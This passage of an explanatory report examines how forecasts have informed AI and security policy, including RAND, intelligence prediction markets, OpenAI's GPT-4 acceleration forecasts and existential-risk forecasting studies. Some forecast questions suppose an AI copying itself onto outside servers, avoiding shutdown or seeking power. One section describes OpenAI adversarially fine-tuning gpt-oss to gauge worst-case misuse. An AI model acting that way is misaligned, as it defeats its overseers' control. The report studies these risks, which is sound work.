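Both are baseline questions, so they don't mention the controls that prompted them. A low probability for 2030 might mean that the controls were working, or that the machines were too hard to build by then even without them. To distinguish these explanations, RAND could have asked for P(Chinese machine by 2030 | controls remain) and P(Chinese machine by 2030 | controls end). The difference between the two might still not have measured the effect of the controls, because Washington might be more likely to keep them if China was making fast progress.

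Dang said that the results would "help inform proposed policy actions". However, *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, a report RAND later published from the project, compares two ways of forecasting, the online crowd and an expert workshop. ThinkTankWeekly (2026), a site that summarises think-tank reports, dates it to May 2026 and reports that the workshop was slightly more accurate. That finding can apply only to the 2026 deadline, since the 2030 question is still open.

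*RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) describes the platform's influence in similar terms. One unnamed government client had received forecasts on several security subjects, including China's AI technology, to make decision makers more aware of unlikely but serious events. Other forecasts were to inform research or commentaries. The overview does not identify any decision that an official made differently because of a forecast. The platform reached "received" on the scale of use, and the only evidence for this comes from the organisations that ran it.

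The platform closed in 2026, but RAND has not made the exact date clear. The RAND Forecasting Initiative left a read-only archive with an undated notice that the programme "has concluded". The notice gives no reason for the closure and doesn't link it to the end of Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund the same year. RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, an interview with the AI researcher Lennart Heim, treats the platform as active and says he left RAND in December 2025, so the closure probably came after that. By the end, 3,433 people had made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions. The archive includes the accuracy of the forecasts, but not what any official did with them.

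### Two platforms inside government

American intelligence agencies had already tried forecasting among their own staff. The Intelligence Community Prediction Market opened on a classified network in 2010, and its users traded with points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. If it had any questions about AI, none is publicly known, so it is relevant here mainly as evidence of how officials treat forecasts on any subject.

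Intelligence reports rarely cited the US intelligence community's prediction market. Samotin and colleagues interviewed one person who estimated that 10 to 20 finished reports had cited it in its whole existence. They found this surprising because a 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner had found the market more accurate than traditional reports. That finding is uncertain because the reports mostly used words instead of numerical probabilities. Five analysts who hadn't written the reports had to read them and supply the probabilities they seemed to imply. If these readers misjudged the intended meaning, the reports would look less accurate than they were. Mandel (2019) replied that the study's conclusion was premature.

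The market closed because no office would take charge of it. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for senior officials, ran it for a time and then handed it back to IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. IARPA's leaders decided their job was to develop new methods, not to operate a finished one, and the funding ran out in 2020. Horowitz wrote elsewhere that nearly all of a dozen government forecasting efforts ended during the Trump years, some because they had run their course and others because they lost support in the bureaucracy.

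Britain started its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on to forecast a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the retreat of Arctic ice and covid rates. By February 2023 it had 2,000 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries, according to INFER (2023). That month the British and American platforms agreed to ask identical questions on subjects including AI, biofuels and the future of the internet, and compare the results. Russell said that both platforms had already had a positive impact on policy, but INFER's announcement gives no example of this and does not include the wording of any AI question.

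James Newport, a former British Treasury adviser who now runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, has since written that the UK closed its internal forecasting market. He gives no date or reason, and no official explanation is publicly known.

The British government has also bought AI forecasts from outside. In January 2024 its science and technology department hired Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, for "assessing and forecasting AI developments, outcomes and risks". Contracts Finder (2024), the government's procurement site, lists a direct award of £66,201 for work up to the end of March. Few public records show a government department paying for AI forecasts. The notice describes the work only in the line quoted above, so it isn't clear whether any of the forecasts were conditional or what the department wanted them for.

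### Why officials avoid numbers

To find out why crowd forecasts had so little effect, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had produced or used intelligence, including analysts, military planners and former senior officials. Sixty percent pointed to bureaucratic politics, 56 percent to a lack of interest among decision makers, and 48 percent to ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8 percent thought the platforms were too hard to use. These percentages are rough because the researchers mainly asked how to make future forecasting programmes permanent, and inferred from the answers what each person thought had gone wrong.

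Fear of blame was part of the bureaucratic problem. One person suspected that middle-ranking officials disliked numerical forecasts because the numbers would leave a record of their mistakes. Another said analysts feared being second-guessed and so avoided new methods that could draw criticism.

Forecasters are judged on their average score over many questions, but officials can be judged on a single decision. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance to an event that then happens. Her Brier score on that question is a poor 0.64, but this adds only 0.0064 to her average across 100 questions. An official who read the same forecast and decided not to prepare may have to explain to a committee why she ignored a one-in-five risk, and it won't be much of a defence that she would have been fine four times out of five.

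An official who ignores a forecast risks much less if the subject never comes up again. She made no public prediction, and most agencies have no rule requiring her to explain why she disagreed with the crowd's forecast. She therefore has an incentive to leave forecasts out of the file.

Conditional forecasts could make this worse. In the invented licensing example, the chance of a major cyberattack was 6 percent with the law and 10 percent without it. A minister might reasonably reject the law because of its costs. If an attack follows, her critics can cite a document showing that she accepted an extra 4 percentage points of risk. If she backs the law and an attack happens anyway, she can't show that it would have been more likely without the law. A baseline forecast of 9 percent would have left her less exposed to blame, though it would also have been less useful to her.

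But a numerical forecast can also protect an official. If she can show that she asked for the best available estimate and acted sensibly on it, she has a better defence than if she had relied on the word "unlikely". Whether this outweighs the danger depends on whether her superiors judge decisions by the reasoning behind them or by how they turned out. After a disaster, they may not have the patience to examine her reasoning.

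Philip Tetlock, who identified the first superforecasters, said at a conference in June 2026 that high-status experts have little reason to give explicit probabilities. "The best they can do is tie", he said, and they may lose status if they are wrong (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). A phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20 to 80 percent, so an expert who uses it can rarely be shown to be wrong. The intelligence market gave senior and junior analysts an equal say, which one interviewee told Samotin and colleagues was disruptive because it challenged the hierarchy.

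Even when an adviser writes down a percentage, it may not reach the person who decides. Newport spent years preparing advice for British ministers, some of whom, he writes, couldn't read a graph properly. He thinks that senior officials and the minister's private office, who check written submissions at a stage called clearance, would probably send back a raw percentage as too technical. If it did get through, he thinks the minister probably wouldn't know what to do with it.

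Newport still thinks probabilities are worth using earlier, while officials are drafting the advice. Two officials may both call an outcome "likely" and then find, when they write down numbers, that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart. They can then find out why and write better advice, even if the final version contains no numbers. If he is right, a forecast could affect a decision without anyone citing it, so a search for citations would miss some of the most practical uses, and an outsider could almost never confirm them. Newport has a stake in this view, because the Swift Centre provides this kind of help and he has complained that funders prefer platforms and research reports.

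His complaint about accuracy is consistent with the American interviews. One interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that most high-stakes foreign policy choices don't depend on whether a probability is 20 or 40 percent. That is too sweeping, because a $3 billion safeguard that would prevent a $10 billion loss is worth buying if the chance of the loss is 40 percent but not if it is 20. But it is a fair criticism of forecasts presented without explaining which choice they would change.

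Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, spoke at the same conference as Tetlock. She wanted predictive tools, including AI, to take her "up to the point of decision", with a human responsible for what came next. Few forecasters would object, since a probability doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable or who should bear it. But her rule doesn't require the responsible person to explain what they did with the forecast.

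Kayyem also said that officials should judge disaster response by the harm it avoids, as when 4,000 people die instead of 100,000. One of the two numbers in such a comparison is always an estimate, so an official who wants credit for lives saved needs someone to forecast, preferably before the disaster, what would happen without her. Kayyem didn't draw this conclusion, but it gives officials a selfish reason to want conditional forecasts, in addition to their reasons to avoid them.

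### Requiring an answer and fitting in

The most direct remedy would be to make ignoring a forecast as visible as following one. Samotin and colleagues asked whether intelligence analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement. Sixty percent of their interviewees said yes. One supporter argued that a written explanation would make it harder for others to use the analysis selectively as it moved up the chain of command. Opponents expected analysts to comply without thinking, or to resent and resist the tool.

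A rule like this would fix only part of the problem, because it would apply to the analyst who writes the report and not to the minister or cabinet secretary who decides. But if the report contains both the crowd's forecast and the analyst's reasons for rejecting it, a later inquiry could at least ask the decision maker whether she believed the forecast or the analyst. Many interviewees also thought little would change without a senior champion. One suggested putting crowd forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, because other offices would then want their own work to have the same influence.

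RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes a gentler approach, in which analysts combine forecasting with methods they already use, such as scenario planning and red teaming, where a group argues the opponent's side. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, had already called for intelligence agencies to include probabilities in their standard methods. RAND's approach addresses the worry about hierarchy, because analysts remain in charge of the judgment and use the crowd as one more source. It also makes the forecast easier to ignore, unless it comes with a duty to explain. RAND published the proposal in May 2026, and no agency is publicly known to have adopted it or changed a decision because of it.

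The Swift Centre took a different approach, testing whether forecasts could be built into advice that an official could use immediately. In February 2026 it launched a competition with forecasts on five AI scenarios, on subjects including the abilities of AI agents, jobs and autonomous weapons. Entrants received a four-page template modelled on the submissions that political leaders read, and had to set out the options for a named leader and recommend one. The Centre received 29 memos, including one on British doctrine for autonomous weapons and another on India's exposure to a crash in the market for AI chips. The judges had experience in fields such as national security, energy and AI policy.

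This deals with several of the obstacles that Newport and the American officials described. The reader gets a recommendation with the forecast behind it, in a familiar format, and doesn't have to work out why the number matters. But the competition couldn't test accountability, since none of the entrants had to defend a real decision. Newport describes policy as two predictions, about what the future will be like and how an intervention would change it. The Centre supplied forecasts about the scenarios, while the entrants had to work out the options. A minister choosing between those options would benefit most from also having a probability for the outcome under each one, estimated by someone who didn't write the recommendation.

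After the judging, the Centre planned to help those who wrote the best memos get them to relevant decision makers. There is no public evidence so far that any of the 29 memos changed a decision.

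## OpenAI's forecasts about the release of GPT-4, 2022 to 2023

Before releasing the language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, OpenAI asked forecasters to predict how different ways of launching it would affect competition between AI developers. These forecasts were about OpenAI's own options, whereas questions on the government platforms were mostly about events in the world and left officials to work out how to respond. Nearly everything outsiders know about this exercise comes from one paragraph in section 2.12 of the *GPT-4 System Card*, a long account of GPT-4's risks that OpenAI published alongside the model.

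### The questions and the published answers

The forecasts were about "acceleration risk", which OpenAI defined as the risk that racing between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and make advanced AI arrive sooner. For example, a rival that saw GPT-4 succeed might cut short the testing of its own model.

OpenAI recruited people with a good record in forecasting competitions, whom it called "expert forecasters". They were similar to superforecasters, though OpenAI didn't use that label. The forecasters predicted how changes to the timing of GPT-4's launch, the communications strategy and the method of commercialisation might affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration risk.

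The client controlled the conditions in these forecasts, unlike in the review of Carlsmith's argument. OpenAI asked how its choices would *affect* the indicators, so the forecasters were presumably estimating causal effects. If they had treated a delay only as evidence about the model, they might have inferred that OpenAI had found a serious fault in it and changed their forecasts for that reason.

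OpenAI published two results. The forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4 by a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter communications strategy than the one for GPT-3. OpenAI gave these as examples of "several things" that would help, so there were probably other findings. It published no findings about commercialisation.

OpenAI also left out the questions, indicators and probabilities, the number of forecasters, how much they disagreed, when they answered and how large the effects were. It thanked about 40 outside testers by name in the system card, but none of the forecasters. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credited four members of staff with "acceleration forecasting": Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker.

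OpenAI's most serious omission is the size of the effects. Suppose, using an invented question and numbers, that one indicator was whether a rival would match GPT-4 by March 2024. The sentence OpenAI published would fit a six-month delay that lowered the probability from 60 to 58 percent, which would give little reason to wait, and also one that lowered it from 60 to 20 percent, which would make the case for waiting much stronger.

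The choice of indicator matters too. Suppose rivals need ten months after GPT-4's release to match it. They would catch up in January 2024 if it launched in March 2023, and in July 2024 if it launched in September 2023. The delay changes the answer to the invented question from yes to no, but the rivals are still ten months behind and may be in just as much of a hurry. In that case, the delay would make advanced AI arrive later, which is part of what OpenAI wanted, but would not improve safety standards.

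### What OpenAI did

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later. It wrote that it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch, partly because of acceleration risk. (Readers who quoted the system card soon after it came out gave the figure as eight months.) OpenAI described the forecasts only as a way to understand that risk better and didn't connect them to the six months of work.

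The six-month delay that forecasters were asked about would have been added to whatever launch date they had in mind. Six months after the actual launch would have been September 2023, and OpenAI didn't wait that long. Nobody outside the company knows when the forecasters answered, though. If OpenAI was planning an earlier launch at the time, it may have adopted part of the delay. There is no evidence that it did, but ruling this out would require a dated copy of the questions.

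OpenAI said it had learned from "recent deployments" that quieter communications may not do much to reduce acceleration, particularly when a product gives people easy access to new abilities. It didn't name the deployments, but ChatGPT, which it had released in November 2022, fits the description. According to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about AI, that launch was so low-key that many employees didn't notice it, including some who worked on safety. Some of those who did notice bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but OpenAI's president announced that it had reached a million users within five days.

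This is decent evidence that OpenAI couldn't control how much attention a product received. It doesn't show that a quieter launch of GPT-4 would have had no effect, and it isn't relevant to the other finding. OpenAI gave no reason for deciding against a further delay.

Because GPT-4 launched in March 2023, OpenAI could have scored only the forecasts that assumed a March launch, and it has published no scores. Later events can't show whether the forecasts about a delay were right. In the week of the launch, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Spring?* (2023), Google announced a medical model and developer tools, Anthropic introduced its Claude chatbot, and China's Tsinghua University launched ChatGLM. These developers must have started work before GPT-4's release, so most of them would probably have gone ahead that spring even if OpenAI had waited. A delay might therefore have achieved little,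 or ChatGPT might already have set off a race, which would have made a pause by the leader unusually valuable.

### How far up the scale the case goes

OpenAI commissioned the forecasts and referred to them in a document it published with the model, so the case reaches "cited" on the scale of use. The forecasts very probably also reached someone involved in the launch, because the *GPT-4 Technical Report* credits Sandhini Agarwal as both co-lead of the system card and launch safety lead. But it lists none of the four people credited with the forecasting among the core contributors to deployment, and no public source shows whether the executives who approved the launch date read the results.

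OpenAI didn't say that anyone weighed the forecasts when choosing how to launch, or that they changed its plans.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March, although it had called acceleration a concern "of particular importance" and considered it for months, and its forecasters had predicted that a delay would reduce it. The forecasters predicted how a delay would affect one kind of risk, but OpenAI didn't report asking them whether reducing that risk justified waiting. Someone could accept all their predictions and still favour a March launch, so the launch doesn't show that OpenAI overrode their advice.

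A more charitable interpretation is that the forecasts were one input among several, which nobody was obliged to follow. OpenAI described the launch as a balance between minimising risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. Waiting until September would have delayed the good uses and the learning. OpenAI also called its approach to forecasting acceleration "still experimental", which would be a fair reason to give the results little weight.

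OpenAI later set up a similar but formal system for safety advice. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. This policy came after GPT-4 and can't show how the leaders made decisions in 2023. But since they can reject recommendations from their own safety group, it would be surprising if experimental forecasts had bound them two years earlier.

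The forecasts probably didn't bind anyone. It is less certain whether OpenAI used them at all in deciding when to release GPT-4. They could have arrived after the company had settled on a date, or the launch team could have seen them as a research project with no bearing on its work. OpenAI's remark about balance doesn't mention them.

A rule set in advance would have made the decision easier to judge. OpenAI already had such a rule for a different situation, and quoted it in a footnote to the same section. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". For GPT-4, OpenAI could have promised to wait if the median forecaster expected a delay to cut the chance of some stated outcome by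 20 percentage points. In a brief on how governments and companies signal their intentions, CSET calls public commitments like this "tying hands", because backing down would harm whoever made them. There was already a precedent, since the Future Fund had published thresholds for changing its mind six months before GPT-4 came out.

### What would settle the matter

Outsiders could judge whether the launch was reasonable if the probabilities were published, but they would need records of the decision to know whether anyone at OpenAI had used the probabilities.

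| Open question | What OpenAI would have to publish |
|---|---|
| How much difference did the forecasters expect a delay to make? | The questions, and each forecaster's probabilities for each launch option |
| Did the forecasts arrive in time to matter? | The date of the forecasts and the date when OpenAI settled on a launch in March |
| Did anyone weigh them? | A memo or minutes from the launch discussions that mention them |
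| Did they change the plan? | The launch plan from before the forecasts, and the reasons for any later changes |

OpenAI may have had good reasons to keep some details of its forecasts private in March 2023, since detailed forecasts about competitors could have revealed to them what it expected and feared. That justification would be weak by the end of 2026, because GPT-4 is several generations old. Publishing the forecasts would still expose the company to the kind of blame that makes officials wary of putting probabilities in writing.

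Recollections of how OpenAI treated the forecasts would be a poor substitute for these records, because the people involved may disagree, as they have about the release of GPT-2. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had described its caution over GPT-2 as suited to a "discontinuous world", in which AI leaps suddenly to human-like intelligence. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy lead who had taken part in the discussions about GPT-2's release, disagreed. He argued that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one, in line with the approach it still follows.

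### Release decisions since GPT-4

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it was working on more reliable estimates of acceleration. No such estimates are publicly known, nor is any later case of an AI developer publishing probabilities conditional on its own release choices. Forecasters also do private work for AI companies, so unpublished forecasts of this kind may exist.

The nearest published case is OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025. It was an open-weight model, so anyone could download and modify it, and OpenAI would have had little power to intervene afterwards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find out what an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars could do with the model. OpenAI trained it to comply with harmful requests, then trained it further to be as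 good as possible at biology and hacking.

The modified model performed worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability in both areas. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the harmful training. The researchers hadn't given rival models the same training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The comparison was therefore somewhat unfavourable to gpt-oss, which makes the reassuring result more credible.

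OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes a question that is almost a conditional forecast. OpenAI asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, and answered that this was "unlikely", without giving a probability. The question was about what open models could do, not whether anyone would use them to cause harm. To forecast harm, OpenAI would have needed to estimate the chance of a biological attack with and without the release, accounting for how many people would try and how often they would fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

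Wallace and colleagues wrote that their findings on gpt-oss "contributed to our decision to release the model", though they didn't say how much and left the final judgment of risk to a wider process within OpenAI. OpenAI has never published a similar statement about the GPT-4 acceleration forecasts. If it had, the GPT-4 case would count as "weighed in a decision".

In two cases from 2026, companies held back models because of what the models could already do. In April, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview broadly because of its hacking abilities. It gave selected partners access so that defenders could prepare before similar abilities spread, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. That plan depended on a prediction about how soon other developers would catch up, but *The Deferral Trap* gives no probability or date for it.

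OpenAI slowed development of its model Astra in August after internal tests. It said it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, which includes the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the slowdown would last until the right safeguards were in place, as the company's framework required. OpenAI was following an if-then commitment, and didn't need to forecast how its rivals would respond to a delay. It had asked forecasters to predict rivals' responses to a delay of GPT-4, but had no public rule for acting on those forecasts.

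## From an existential-risk tournament to a grant programme, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI has never explained what, if anything, its acceleration forecasts changed. Open Philanthropy's use of forecasts is better documented. In November 2023 it invited proposals for new tests of AI systems, and the programme later awarded $25 million. Its published case for the programme cited a forecasting tournament and a follow-up study, both run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

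### The tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Over four stages, they revised their own forecasts and reasons as they worked in teams, and each team wrote up its members' main arguments. Rose Hadshar, who published the AI results with the institute, explains that the institute gave prizes for good written reasons because it wanted participants to improve one another's forecasts as well as their own.

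For questions about years after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts but were scored on how well they predicted the forecasts of the other superforecasters and experts, so they could report unpopular opinions without lowering their scores. For example, a participant who thought AI had a 5 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, but expected the typical superforecaster to say 0.4 percent, could enter both numbers honestly, and only the 0.4 would affect her score.

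For AI, the institute defined extinction as a human population below 5,000 and a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The medians for 2100 were:

| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI domain experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores (top fifth) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| AI domain experts with the best reciprocal scores (top fifth) | 3% | 0.24% |

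The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. This is at most limited support for the lower figures. There is some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also do well on short-range questions, but superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, and the top fifth of AI experts was just five people.

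Four months of discussion did little to reduce the disagreement between the two sides. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since nobody would check their long-range forecasts and embarrass them if they were wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

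A funder might have learned more from how the participants would have spent money. The institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000, and then the time of 100 new researchers, among different existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought extinction from AI very unlikely. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second only when the institute asked them, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks. Hadshar suggests this may be because they thought work on AI was short of money. A funder who saw only the 0.38 percent could easily have concluded that AI should not be the priority for new grants.

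### Extinction risk if AGI arrives

The tournament's forecasts of extinction caused by AI were all baseline forecasts. The institute asked for conditional forecasts only in a survey after the tournament, which participants answered alone and with no reward for accuracy. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023), the survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023. The baselines in this table come from the same people's tournament answers.

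| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The experts' baseline forecast was about nine times the superforecasters'. With AGI assumed and another century allowed, the experts' forecast was little more than twice as high. But the gap grew from about 2 to 4 percentage points, so it isn't clear that the condition brought the groups closer.

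The conditional figures are useful in another way, because they let a reader keep the superforecasters' view of the danger and substitute a different view of when AGI will arrive. The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13 percent chance. Their baseline then implies a risk of about 0.11 percent if AGI doesn't arrive by 2070:

0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × 0.11% ≈ 0.225%.

A few months later, the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument put AGI by 2070 at 40 percent. With that figure, the same sum gives

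0.40 × 1% + 0.60 × 0.11% ≈ 0.47%,

or about double. The calculation is rough because it combines medians, but it shows how much of a low baseline can come from doubts about timing.

### Looking for a crux

Open Philanthropy recommended a $150,000 grant for the institute to find out why people disagreed so much about AI risk. The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 people on each side. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group were all domain experts. Open Philanthropy's staff and others in effective altruism (a movement that has long worried about AI) had referred them to the institute, so the funder helped to choose one side of a debate about its own priorities.

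Participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and over video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports each group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the project's arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so the disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding.

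The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would narrow their disagreement, preferably by 2030. On average, the answer to one of the best cruxes would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by only about 5 percent, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them. The concerned group would be somewhat less worried if AI progressed for years without one. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, although people often argue about them.

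There is a mathematical reason why good cruxes are so rare. Take an invented one: whether an AI system will copy itself onto outside servers before 2030. A concerned forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 24 percent if it does and 4 percent if it doesn't. A sceptic says 1 percent and 0.1 percent. If both think the event has an 80 percent chance, their baselines are 20 and 0.82 percent, a gap of 19.2 points. The average gap once they know the answer is

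0.8 × (24 − 1) + 0.2 × (4 − 0.1) = 19.2 points,

so they can't expect the answer to bring them closer at all. Now suppose the sceptic gives the event only a 20 percent chance. Her baseline drops to 0.28 percent. An observer who splits the difference and calls the event 50 percent likely would expect the gap to shrink from 19.7 points to about 13.5. Unless the two would swap places after one of the answers, a question can close a gap on average only if they disagree about what the answer will be.

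The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, and the concerned group saw an 88 percent chance. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, through extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. A large part of the disagreement was therefore about how quickly AI would change the world, along with how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

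The institute needed conditional forecasts to find these cruxes, because it had to know what each person would believe after learning either answer. But, as in the review of Carlsmith's argument, the conditions were not grants that Open Philanthropy could make or refuse.

### Building a conditional tree

The institute's conditional trees study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, used a more systematic way to find such questions. Its 24 interviews lasted about an hour each, and the researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions. In detail, the method worked like this:

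1. The interviewer asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. This was the end of the tree.
2. The interviewee named an event, often dated 2030, that would raise this figure substantially and had at least a 10 percent chance of happening. The event became a branch, and the interviewee gave a new probability of extinction assuming it happened.
3. They repeated this for two later dates, typically 2050 and 2070. An event could be likely enough to include even if it had a 10 percent chance only after an earlier event on the same path.
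4. A writing team turned the branches into questions with exact criteria. A branch such as "major progress" on some problem needed a test that would settle whether the progress had happened.
5. Eight superforecasters rated the resulting questions at about a minute each. The researchers chose a shortlist of 13, including two from Metaculus, for more careful forecasts. The superforecasters were to spend around 20 minutes on each, while 11 concerned experts each answered a random three or six.

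To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction the answer would remove on average. For a probability p, the standard measure of uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is 1 when p is 50 percent and 0 when the person is certain either way. A question's score is the expected fall in H divided by its starting value, so a question whose answer would settle the matter scores 100 percent.

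One superforecaster's real answers show how this works. The event was that, by 2030, AI systems would be cutting many people off from basic parts of life, for example by keeping at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens out of a national election. He or she gave this a 0.5 percent chance. The forecaster's baseline for extinction was 0.1 percent, rising to 10 percent if the event happened. The forecast if it doesn't happen follows from these numbers:

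(0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) ÷ 99.5% ≈ 0.05%.

The forecaster's uncertainty at the start is H(0.1%) = 0.01141. The expected uncertainty after learning the answer is

0.005 × H(10%) + 0.995 × H(0.05%) = 0.00854.

The score is therefore 1 − 0.00854 ÷ 0.01141, or 25 percent. That is very high for an event with a 1-in-200 chance. It is so high because half the extinction risk this person saw lay in futures where the event happens, so even learning that it won't happen would halve the forecast.

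A question about a likely event can score close to zero. The superforecasters gave a 35 percent chance that AI systems would be buying more than $1 million of goods or services a year on their own by 2030. The question scored 0.02 percent because their forecasts of extinction hardly depended on the answer.

These were the average scores for the top five questions in each group, with two appearing on both lists:

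| Event | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and experts think the response has not reduced the danger | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI cuts many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power, by 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
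| Experts say by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and fairly cheap | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI spending is high by 2070, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system by 2070 is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence by 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

The superforecasters tended to prefer questions about visible harm, while the experts tended to prefer questions about alignment. The order within each column is less reliable. The forecaster in the worked example contributed most of the 3.6 percent, and the other seven averaged about 0.5 percent. Among the superforecasters, none of the differences between questions was statistically significant. Only four to six experts answered each question.

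The row about aligned AI also shows that people can interpret the same condition in opposite ways. On average, the experts' forecasts of extinction rose by half if no aligned AGI existed by 2070. The superforecasters' forecasts fell by about a fifth, probably because they took the condition to mean that no AGI existed at all. To find out whether failing to align AGI is dangerous, forecasters would have to be told to assume that AGI existed.

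The researchers then asked the superforecasters about every combination of four high-scoring events: the million deaths, the mass exclusion, the power-seeking system and the cheap pathogens. Among the seven who replied, the average forecast of extinction would be 10.7 times as high as before if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did. The four events are usable warning signs, but the forecasts don't cover how to prevent them. McCaslin and colleagues leave forecasts of which policies would reduce the risk to a later stage of the work.

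### Open Philanthropy's request for better benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. It becomes saturated when the best systems score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them or measure how fast they are improving. In its November 2023 request, Open Philanthropy offered grants of roughly $300,000 to $3 million for benchmarks that test AI agents, systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks, on realistic, difficult work. It wanted the hardest tasks to take a human professional at least a few hours.

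Open Philanthropy's main reason was that existing benchmarks couldn't settle whether AI would soon transform the world. Most tested answers to self-contained questions, and even perfect scores on the simple web tasks in some agent benchmarks might not show how close AI was to doing more consequential work. Open Philanthropy cited the institute's work in two notes to this argument. In the first, it used the tournament as an example of people with different starting views drawing different conclusions from the same evidence, since participants broadly agreed on how fast benchmark scores would rise. In the second, it cited the follow-up study, then unpublished, for "preliminary evidence" that harder and more realistic benchmarks can change minds. It added that sceptics and concerned experts had made the same forecasts for benchmarks such as MATH, a set of maths problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice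 exam in many subjects.

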